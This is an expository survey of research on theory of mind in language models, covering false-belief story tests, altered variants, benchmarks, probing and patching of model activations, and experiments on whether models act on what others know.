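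Researchers have also tested much deeper nesting. An example of a sixth-order statement is "Ann thinks that Bob hopes that Cara believes that Dan knows that Eve wants Fred to think the shop is shut". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared models with adults on questions about nested mental states and found that GPT-4 did better than the adults at the sixth order. Adults find such sentences difficult largely because they lose track of them. A model can refer back to every word of the text, so its advantage need not come from a better understanding of people.

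### Small changes, wrong answers

Soon after Kosinski released his first results, Tomer Ullman altered two of the stories in ways that should have removed the character's false belief. He then measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to attribute that belief to the character anyway (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023).

When the bag was made of transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend had told her to ignore the label and she believed the friend, and still 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

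GPT-3.5 made similar errors in the stories about the cat. It expected John to look where the cat had been, even when both containers were transparent or Mark had phoned to say he was going to move the cat. It also answered that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was still in the basket (99%).

The results also depended on how Ullman asked the question. When Sam was "delighted" to find the transparent bag and the model had to name what she loved eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn. Ullman had first reported a mistake here too, with the model favouring chocolate, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his text. An accident like this can easily distort the result of a test that gives each story only once, in one wording.

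Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, just as a complete failure on 213 × 261 would count for more than correct answers to a hundred easy multiplication problems that a machine might have memorised. He also rejected the claim that we must either accept that a machine that passes has theory of mind or stop using the tests on children. As with the mirror test, a test can work for children and still mislead us about a machine.

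Kosinski replied that a few examples from two of his 40 tasks could not show how often a model fails, or that it lacks the ability altogether. He also pointed out that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was. These are fair points about method. But when Kosinski added his own controls, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved only a fifth of the tasks, so Ullman was largely right about the models of that time.

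Natalie Shapira and her colleagues then applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories. In their tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025). Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so both models were making a systematic error, apparently by following the label. GPT-4 had done well on Kosinski's control in which Sam opened the bag, but it failed when Sam could see through the bag.

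*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for such failures. It uses a program that builds stories from simple actions: people enter and leave rooms, move things, salt an apple, talk in private, get distracted or watch in secret. After each action, the program updates its record of where everything is, what each character believes, and what each believes about the others. It can then generate questions such as "Does Anne think that Charles knows the apple is salted?" and work out the answers without a language model.

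To find difficult stories, the program extends a plot three actions at a time and prefers plots with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the chosen model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far, and h(s) is a penalty for plots that seem unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of characters. The program therefore keeps extending the stories that the model gets wrong.

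The study's headline scores, from the hardest sets, were 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, but each is the lowest of 18 results for that model. In a wider sample of questions about stories that the program had designed to make the models fail, GPT-4o averaged 61% and Llama 57%. Because the program selects for failure, even these averages don't measure how often the models would go wrong on ordinary stories.

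Sclar and colleagues also showed why a test should not rely on randomly generated plots. When they randomly generated stories about people coming, going and moving things, at least 78% of the stories contained no question on which the characters' beliefs would differ. A model could do well on such a test without distinguishing one character's beliefs from another's.

### Failures of belief and failures of the test

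People fail some of the altered stories too. Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on Ullman's kinds of alteration and found that they failed on half of those kinds. The GPT models also did poorly, as they had in Ullman's experiments. People have theory of mind despite these failures, so failing those particular stories isn't enough to show that a model lacks it. Some of the stories may be ambiguous, or people may skim the text and answer the familiar version. A model may also answer the familiar version, which is still a defect if it is supposed to track a real person's beliefs.

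A different reply, which came up earlier in connection with GPT-4o, is that models get the physical world wrong and the minds right. Pi and colleagues tested this by adding one fact at a time to the stories with transparent containers. For each version they collected 20 answers to each of 14 stories:

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
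| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

The last row checks that the improvement did not come merely from adding a longer sentence about recognition. Another version, in which she "visualizes" the contents, brought GPT-4 to only 56%, so the important addition was that she recognised what was in the container.

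These numbers support the reply only in part. Explaining that anyone could see inside the container did not help, so the meaning of "transparent" was probably not the difficulty. GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at ice cream through glass will know that it is ice cream. The step from seeing to knowing is one of the basic generalisations that theory-theorists attribute to people, so a model needs less theory of mind to answer when the story supplies that step. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but fall short of a robust, human-like ability.

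Sclar and colleagues offer stronger evidence that models fail for reasons other than trouble representing beliefs. They separated questions on which the characters' beliefs differed from questions on which every character would give the same answer. GPT-4o scored 58% when beliefs differed and 37% when they didn't, and Llama scored 49% and 31%. The same-answer questions should be easier, since the model only has to follow what happened. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to poor tracking of events. A tendency to answer as if some character is mistaken could also contribute.

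In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained newer models on false-belief tasks. They predicted that such training would lead a model to attribute false beliefs to characters in any story that resembled a classic test, even if the container was transparent. They asked for tests with radically different patterns, because replacing a marble and a basket with a flower and a suitcase may leave the plot unchanged.

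Training can raise scores. When Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their generated stories, its accuracy on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne-style questions, rose from 68% to 95%. Its score on FANToM, a test based on long conversations, stayed near zero. The researchers attribute this to the conversations being longer than any of the training stories. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only the ToMi score would have greatly overestimated what the model had learned.

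Models may also pass false-belief tests by using a general ability that is neither a shortcut nor specific to understanding minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that models pass false-belief stories partly by detecting mismatches between a representation and the world. The same kind of mismatch occurs when a photograph is out of date.

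### Whether reasoning models do better

Reasoning models can write out who saw what before they answer, which should help with altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They could switch Claude's reasoning off, so they could compare the same model with and without it.

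The models made few mistakes on the standard tests. All of them passed the Sally-Anne stories, and Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the second-order version. GPT-5 made one partial mistake on the whole battery, whereas most models in 2023 had done worse on it than children aged seven to ten.

Because Ullman's paper was public, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, a man called Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" and reads the label. In another, a friend tells him to ignore the label. Excluding two stories that nearly every model failed, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning on and 7 out of 10 with it off. With reasoning off, it first answered that Jake would believe his own false label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

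De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it more reliable. They draw on earlier research finding that the training behind reasoning models mostly helps them find solutions the original model could sometimes reach. They also noticed that reasoning models often listed what each character knew unprompted, a technique other researchers had needed to request. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was small, and Claude with its reasoning off is not the same as Claude before that training. A better test would sample many answers from a model before and after the training and check whether the earlier version ever finds the right ones.

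The two stories that the models mostly failed depended on what Adu could see when he came back into the room. In one, he leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while he is away. In the other, he leaves the flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude called the second story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Only GPT-5 earned any points on either story, with half marks on the aquarium one.

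De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these stories requires picturing the scene, which is hard for a system that works with text. For the story with the chest, the explanation may be simpler. In Ullman's version, John "looks around the room" when he returns. The new version leaves this out and ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful reader could think the question is about what Adu believes as he walks through the door. De Haan and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would have given the same "wrong" answer.

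They also reproduce results from another group's tests of somewhat older models on a paraphrased version of ToMi. They cite these results as evidence that reasoning helps, but the separate scores for false and true beliefs are less encouraging. "Effort" in the table sets how much OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reason before they answer.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
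|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average score hardly changed. It seems to have become more likely to assume that the character was wrong, as Pang and colleagues had predicted for models with special training. Faulty questions could also have lowered its true-belief score, but GPT-4o answered 80.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. Extra effort helped o1 with true beliefs, so reasoning doesn't always produce this bias. Reasoning also made Claude more robust on one set of stories, but that doesn't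 show that reasoning models are robust in general.

The Strange Stories have also become easy for some models that do not write out their reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026) adapted the stories to vary the number of helpful clues and the amount of distracting information. Of the five models they tested, the earlier and smaller ones depended heavily on the number of clues, but GPT-4o performed comparably to people even in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o also gave the inconsistent answers about containers of fruit and foreign films, so human-level scores on stories evidently don't require a single consistent model of how minds work.

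### Looking beyond one correct answer

A model can give the right final answer while getting much of the story wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also represent Bob as thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

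*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for testing everything a model attributes to the characters. The benchmark has 895 stories from ToMBench and 22,343 beliefs that the characters hold. The model must first list the relevant facts and beliefs in each story. It then labels each belief in seven ways, including whether it is true, how deeply it is nested, how the character acquired it and who else has access to the information.

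The best model scored 61.63% on listing and 85.95% on labelling. The listing score, F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R), combines precision (P), the share of the model's listed items that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the expected items it found. A model can't score well by listing every possible item, because wrong items lower P. The models had particular trouble working out which facts each character knew and whether that knowledge was private or shared.

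These scores depend partly on a language model, because Bawatneh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the answer key for the whole benchmark. They chose it after comparing candidates against human annotations of 21 other stories. A model may lose marks for disagreeing with Claude when Claude is wrong. There are also many reasonable ways to list the beliefs in a story, so the best model's score of 61.63% doesn't mean that it misunderstood more than a third of what was going on.

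Most story tests also measure belief at only one moment, whereas people change their minds during a conversation. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, had language models generate conversations with planned changes of belief. In one example, Alex wants to book a same-day table at a restaurant, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The researchers asked six models what the character believed before and after the change, and when the change happened.

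With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 63.9% on the current belief and 67.5% on when the belief had changed, but only 27.7% on the earlier belief. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, recalled the earlier belief 40.9% of the time. Two small Llama models scored 12.1% and 15.6%, well below chance, which suggests that they favoured a wrong option, perhaps the newer belief.

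Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a memory problem, similar to how recent information crowds out older information in people. They had no human comparison group, and their six models were fairly old or small and included none of the leading reasoning models. Tracking earlier beliefs matters for explanation because a tutor who knows only that a student now has the right answer can't refer back to the misunderstanding that led to the wrong one.

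Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so the scores don't measure today's best systems. A higher score from a newer model would still need the same checks.

### Signs of a shortcut, and signs of a bad test

A high score probably comes from a shortcut if:

- the model does well when characters are wrong but badly on matched stories in which they are right;
- always giving the same answer would earn a similar score;
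- the score collapses when a character learns the truth in an unfamiliar way, such as through glass or from a friend;
- the names and objects are new but the plot is a standard one, and the model fails when the plot changes too;
- training on similar stories raised the score without improving performance on other kinds of test.

A low score may be the test's fault if:

- adults fail the same questions, or nobody has asked them;
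- the model also gets plain facts about the story wrong;
- the answer key assumes something that the story leaves open, such as whether a character looked around the room;
- the model succeeds when the researchers ask what is most likely instead of what is certain;
- the researchers selected the stories because that model had failed them.

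## Looking inside a model for representations of belief

Story tests give only indirect evidence of how a model arrives at the answer "the basket". If a developer has released the model's weights, researchers can examine the computation directly, as the mechanism standard requires.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The model produces its next word from the activation of the last token, so if the answer is "blue", attention heads have to move that information from the story to the end of the question. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several of these studies, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in all.

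### Reading a belief with a probe

A linear probe tests whether researchers can read a particular fact off these activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The method has four steps:

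1. Label each statement twice, once for whether it is true in the story and once for whether it is true according to Noor. The labels disagree when she has missed the swap.
2. Run the story and statement through the model, and record the output of one attention head at the last token.
3. Find a weight for each number in that output, so that the weighted sum is high when the statement is true according to Noor and low when it is false.
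4. Apply the same weights to new stories and count how often they give the right label.

Without changing the model, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true for Noor as σ(w·x + b), where x is the head's output, w is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

If a head encoded only the facts of the story, its probe would be right about Noor's belief when she saw the swap and wrong when she missed it. With equal numbers of each version, the probe would score 50%, the same as guessing.

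Zhu and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers. Probes on many heads could accurately read the facts. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at reading the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. A single probe on some heads could distinguish all four combinations of the two labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the factual signal as the model's own belief, but "a signal for what is true in the story" is a safer description, since a model can follow a story without believing it.

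Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. A probe for the largest model had up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, so it might have been picking up accidental patterns. To check, they also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. With the real labels, accuracy for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B.

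They then changed the wording in ways that should not have affected what the character believed. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered the accuracy for the character's belief, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped, generally lowered it too. Accuracy for the factual signal stayed at about 95% or higher. So models' activations, like their answers, are sensitive to wording.

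The factual signal may be less impressive than it looks, because the probe read it with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to follow the plot well, so the probe may have detected something simpler, such as whether the statement named the last milk mentioned in the story.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers choose the probe's weights using labels they already know, and the rest of the model may never combine the numbers in that way. To learn whether the model uses the information, they have to change those numbers and see whether the model's answer changes.

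### Steering and patching

One way to change it is steering, which means adding numbers to the activations to push them in a chosen direction. Zhu and colleagues pushed selected heads towards "true for the character, false in fact" and asked the models what the character believed:

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
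| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Steering along random directions had little effect, so the models' answers depend on something in this direction. Mistral improved overall. DeepSeek got many more false beliefs right but solved almost no additional pairs, so steering seems mainly to have made it more likely to answer that the character was wrong. Bortoletto and colleagues had more success with another way of choosing the direction. The chat version of Llama-2-13B went from solving 47% of the pairs to 91%, improving on both true and false beliefs.

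Zhu and colleagues had found the direction on a task where Mistral inferred a character's belief from what the character saw. They also applied it to a task where Mistral had to infer the belief from what the character did. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. This is modest evidence that the two inferences share a representation, as they should if Mistral has a causal model of minds.

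A patching experiment copies activity from one story into another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a simple example:

1. Run the model on "Anna believes the cup is red" and save the output of one component.
2. Run it on "Anna believes the cup is blue" and ask what colour Anna thinks the cup is. It answers "blue".
3. Run the second text again, but replace that component's output with the saved one and let the rest of the computation continue normally.
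4. Check whether the answer changes to "red".

If replacing a component's output changes the model's answer, that output helps to determine the answer. Researchers also try random replacements of the same size to make sure they haven't merely disrupted the model.

Steele and colleagues also found a case in which probing and patching supported different conclusions. Their text was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished the colour in Anna's belief from the colour in reality. But the part of the activation that controlled which colour the model reported worked almost identically for both. A patch trained to change the model's answers about Anna's belief changed its answers about reality roughly 90% as strongly. The probe had detected a real distinction, but the selection between belief and reality happened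 elsewhere in the model.

The model made that choice at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues replaced part of the activation there with activation from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was every time, and never gave the colour from the other text. So they had copied something like "report the belief", with no particular colour attached. A patch like this can sometimes change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, but removing this part from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B also cut correct answers about belief from 96% to zero.

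### How models keep track of who knows what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out a longer sequence of steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model first marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for the second character and second object together with the mark for the second drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the last token and match the ones stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves the mark for "second drink". It then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee" itself, much as a reader finds a page number in an index and then turns to the page. Prakash and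 colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

To test this account, they wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. They copied the activation of the last token from this story into the original one. After layer 56, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the model had already retrieved the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the patch carried "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story, but it would be hard to explain if the model had already retrieved "tea".

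Another set of stories included a sentence about whether one character could observe the other. If Carla can't observe Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his jar. Patching in the visibility sentence from a story in which she can observe him changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in the jar. Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback adds what Bob did to what Carla knows, but are less sure exactly what information it retrieves.

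Steele and colleagues found a similar dependence on what characters can see. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a character's belief, adding a sentence about who could see whom almost never changed the answer. The three models with about 7 billion adjustable numbers solved the painting stories reliably, but the three with about 3 billion failed at them or solved them unreliably.

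These results are good evidence that the models compute some beliefs from what characters could see. However, a character in the restaurant who misses an action doesn't know the result but isn't mistaken about it. Prakash and colleagues did find that the mechanism extended to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. The first two lookbacks also have little to do with minds specifically, since a model could presumably use them to answer a plain question about what is in the cup.

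### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues tested whether models use machinery specific to reasoning about minds. They wrote matched tasks about beliefs, photographs and variables in Python code. In each task, one of these records a state of the world, the world changes, and the model must answer a question about the record.

| Task | The record goes out of date | The record is up to date |
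|---|---|---|
| Where would Alice go to find the food truck? | She sees it on Elm Avenue and drives away, then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | She sees Bob move it |
| Where does the photograph show the truck? | A photographer takes the picture before Bob moves it | The photographer takes it afterwards |
| What is the second item in list b? | b is a copy of list a, and the program then changes a | b is another name for list a, so it changes too |

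The belief and photograph tasks also came in versions about dyed hair and a library book. Sahin and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in whether the record was out of date, in the correct answer, or in both. They patched one attention head at a time at the last token.

To change only whether the record was out of date, they swapped the locations. In one story Alice misses a move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the other she sees a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She should look on Elm Avenue in both. If a patch carries "out of date" from the first story into the second, the model should favour the second story's old location, Juniper Lane. As with the beer, this answer is wrong in both stories, so the patch can't have produced it by carrying over the correct answer.

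They measured each head's effect with the score

s = (logit of predicted answer − logit of original answer)<sub>after patch</sub> − (the same difference)<sub>before patch</sub>

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word. Each extra point in the gap between two words' logits multiplies the odds of the first word against the second by about 2.7.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the attention heads that mattered most for determining whether Alice's belief was out of date were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most for retrieving the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. In Gemma-2-27B, the belief heads also came before the retrieval heads.

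Sahin and colleagues then added each head's score for the out-of-date change to its score for the answer change. Across all 1,920 heads in Qwen, these sums had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores when both things changed at once, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two sets of scores alone. Detecting that a record is out of date and fetching an answer therefore seem to be largely separate jobs in the model, with effects that roughly add up. This result covers only how the jobs combine within belief stories, so it doesn't show that photographs use the same heads.

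The evidence for that comes from comparing and steering the heads. The scores for the out-of-date change had correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. Sahin and colleagues then selected 22 heads that mattered for out-of-date beliefs. They calculated how the outputs of these heads differed, on average, between out-of-date and current records in each task, and used the three differences to steer the model on belief stories. They measured the shift towards the other answer, compared with a random direction of the same size:

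| Where the steering direction came from | Shift on belief stories, in logits |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | +20.9 |
| Photographs | +23.2 |
| Python code | +15.6 |

A direction computed from photographs worked slightly better on beliefs than the direction computed from beliefs, even though the researchers tested the belief direction on the same stories they had computed it from. Reversing the directions reversed the effects, and shuffling them among the 22 heads reduced the effects to less than one logit. The unshuffled directions produced large shifts in the model's preferences, but these shifts don't measure what share of its answers changed.

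Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker. On photograph stories, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had only 23%. On code, the belief and photograph directions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code direction. So the tasks share a signal, but the photograph and code tasks also seem to involve something specific to each.

The out-of-date answer in the stories is also always the location mentioned first, so the heads might have been tracking word order. Sahin and colleagues checked this with 144 short programs in which they varied the positions separately. The pattern of the heads' outputs matched whether b was a copy (correlation 0.85) much better than it matched any of the positions (at most 0.21). Patching still worked when the correct answers were in the same position.

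They also tested how the earlier signal affects the later heads. In stories where Alice has a true belief, those heads draw more on the truck's current location. Adding the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories made the heads draw more on the old location. Subtracting it in false-belief stories did the opposite. This suggests that the signal helps direct where the model looks up the answer. It is only part of the explanation, because subtracting the difference switched just 5% of the answers in false-belief stories, and adding it switched 31% in true-belief stories.

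### Comparison with the human brain

Neuroscientists use a similar comparison to find the brain regions involved in theory of mind. People in a scanner read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs or maps. *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* gives the examples of a girl who looks for shoes her mother has moved and a photograph of a boy with long hair who has since had it cut.

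Researchers most often discuss the right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear. According to Sahin and colleagues, it responds much more to false beliefs than to the same content in a photograph, map or sign. In the imaging study *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, 462 adults without autism showed this difference in the junction on both sides of the brain and in several other regions.

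Differences in method may partly explain why the human region distinguishes beliefs from photographs, whereas the heads in Qwen distinguish out-of-date records from current ones. Subtracting the brain's response to photographs from its response to beliefs removes whatever the two have in common, so it wouldn't reveal a shared mechanism for out-of-date records. Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share, and acknowledge that their models may also have circuits specific to beliefs.

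The human region may also be less specialised than the contrast suggests. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a review of brain-imaging studies, notes that some researchers link the region to representing perspectives in general, whether or not they belong to a mind.

### Whether a general mechanism can be a theory of mind

If a model treats Alice as a kind of camera, it may be missing much of what makes her state a belief, because a camera doesn't want anything or act on what it records. The strictest mechanism standard requires the same computation that people use, so a model without anything like the specialised human system would fail it.

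On the other hand, theory of mind can be built from general parts. People's understanding of each other is real even though it relies on memory and language. Understanding false beliefs requires grasping that a representation can differ from the world, and the shared signal seems to track exactly this difference. Steele, Wen and Han's companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), makes the general explanation more plausible. It found that models use overlapping mechanisms to keep reality apart from beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, and that belief had no special status among them.

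The general mechanism is therefore not evidence against theory of mind, but it isn't enough for it either. The model still has to work out that Alice's belief is out of date, and the corresponding step in the other tasks requires different information. Alice's case depends on the fact that people who don't see a change usually don't learn of it, the photograph on when it was taken, and the program on what copying a list does. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, by which point the model had probably done most of this processing. The experiments on who can see whom come closer to testing this earlier step, which is also where GPT-4 seemed to go wrong in the stories with transparent containers. To predict what Alice will do, the model must also combine her belief with what she wants.

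The finding weakens Bloom and German's case for treating a pass on a false-belief test as good evidence. If a model can pass largely by using a signal that works equally well for photographs, then passing mostly shows that it can keep an old record separate from the present state of the world. Researchers could learn more by varying things that photographs lack, such as what Alice wants, whom she trusts and what she infers from hearsay.

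### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small beside today's leading systems, though Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B. They analysed only stories for which the models answered correctly, so their results don't explain why models fail. None of the studies examined how a reasoning model uses the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model that first writes "Alice did not see the move" can refer back to that sentence, and might depend less on the internal steps these studies found.

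The stories are also very simple. Sahin and colleagues used three plots, each with one change and two possible answers, and didn't test beliefs about beliefs. With only two locations, a signal that means "consult Alice's belief" is hard to distinguish from one that means "prefer the old location". The researchers suggest using three or more locations, or giving Alice and Bob different beliefs, to see whether the signal leads the model to the right person's belief.

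## Testing whether a model acts on what others know

Story tests and activation experiments both judge a model by its answer to a question about someone's belief. An AI agent at work rarely gets such a question. An agent that skipped a test, for example, has to take into account that the engineer doesn't know and tell her, without being prompted and while it is busy with something else.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

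*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) introduced two terms for this difference. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, or to state what it believes, wants or knows. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to that agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also calls this difference the knowing-doing gap.

We usually assume that people who can tell what others know will also act on it. Someone who knows that a friend hasn't heard the news, for example, will not normally talk as though she had. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, which often reason inconsistently from one question to the next.

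They measure literal theory of mind by how many of a partner's moves a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible against that particular partner:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the player's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play.

The first experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If that move is Rock, the best reply is always Paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

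Llama-2-70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than random play. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have cut this to about 0.05. The textbook solution to the game is to choose each of the three moves with equal probability, since no opponent can exploit that, but it gives up wins against an opponent whose play never changes.

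To test whether the model had simply failed to consult its prediction, Riemer and colleagues had another model, Mixtral, predict the partner's move before each choice and then gave it that prediction. The predictions were right 92% of the time, but Mixtral's regret was still 0.64. They also told Llama-3-70B the partner's actual next move. Its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game by trial and error. So part of the problem was choosing the winning reply even when the model knew the partner's move, which is a weakness in using the rules of the game and has little to do with understanding minds.

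The simple program also shows that an agent can play this game almost perfectly by keeping a record of moves and rewards, without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by the problem an agent solves, whether or not it has an explicit model of another mind. A model that can't beat a partner who always plays Rock is unlikely to adapt well to people, but beating that partner is poor evidence that the model understands people.

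A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern. It predicted only 64% of its partner's moves in the same game, but its regret was just 0.07. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner that varied its moves in the style of tit for tat. So a model can act well without predicting well, and it may not act as well with a different partner.

Literal theory of mind is sometimes all a user needs. A manager who asks a chatbot how a client will take bad news still decides for herself what to say. But when an agent writes to the client on its own, a correct belief about the client helps only if it affects the message.

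### SimpleToM and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, made an early measurement of the gap between stating a belief and using it. Their 1,147 stories have two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. They asked the models three questions about each story:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
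- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she will probably pay, and it is reasonable for her to pay. The stories never state that the character is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model has to work this out from ordinary knowledge about things like shops and cans. Three human annotators had to approve every part of a story before it entered the test. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

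| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it usually called her unreasonable for buying the can. Its score on these judgments was far below chance, which points to a systematic error resembling the curse of knowledge. Writing out its reasoning didn't reliably help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would worry about the snake and call animal control.

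Gu and colleagues then added the first question and the model's own answer to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on what the character would do rose from 67% to 97%, and its score on whether this was reasonable rose from 25% to 84%. The model could evidently draw the right conclusions once the prompt stated what the character didn't know. GPT-4o also improved, but still scored only 42% on whether the behavior was reasonable.

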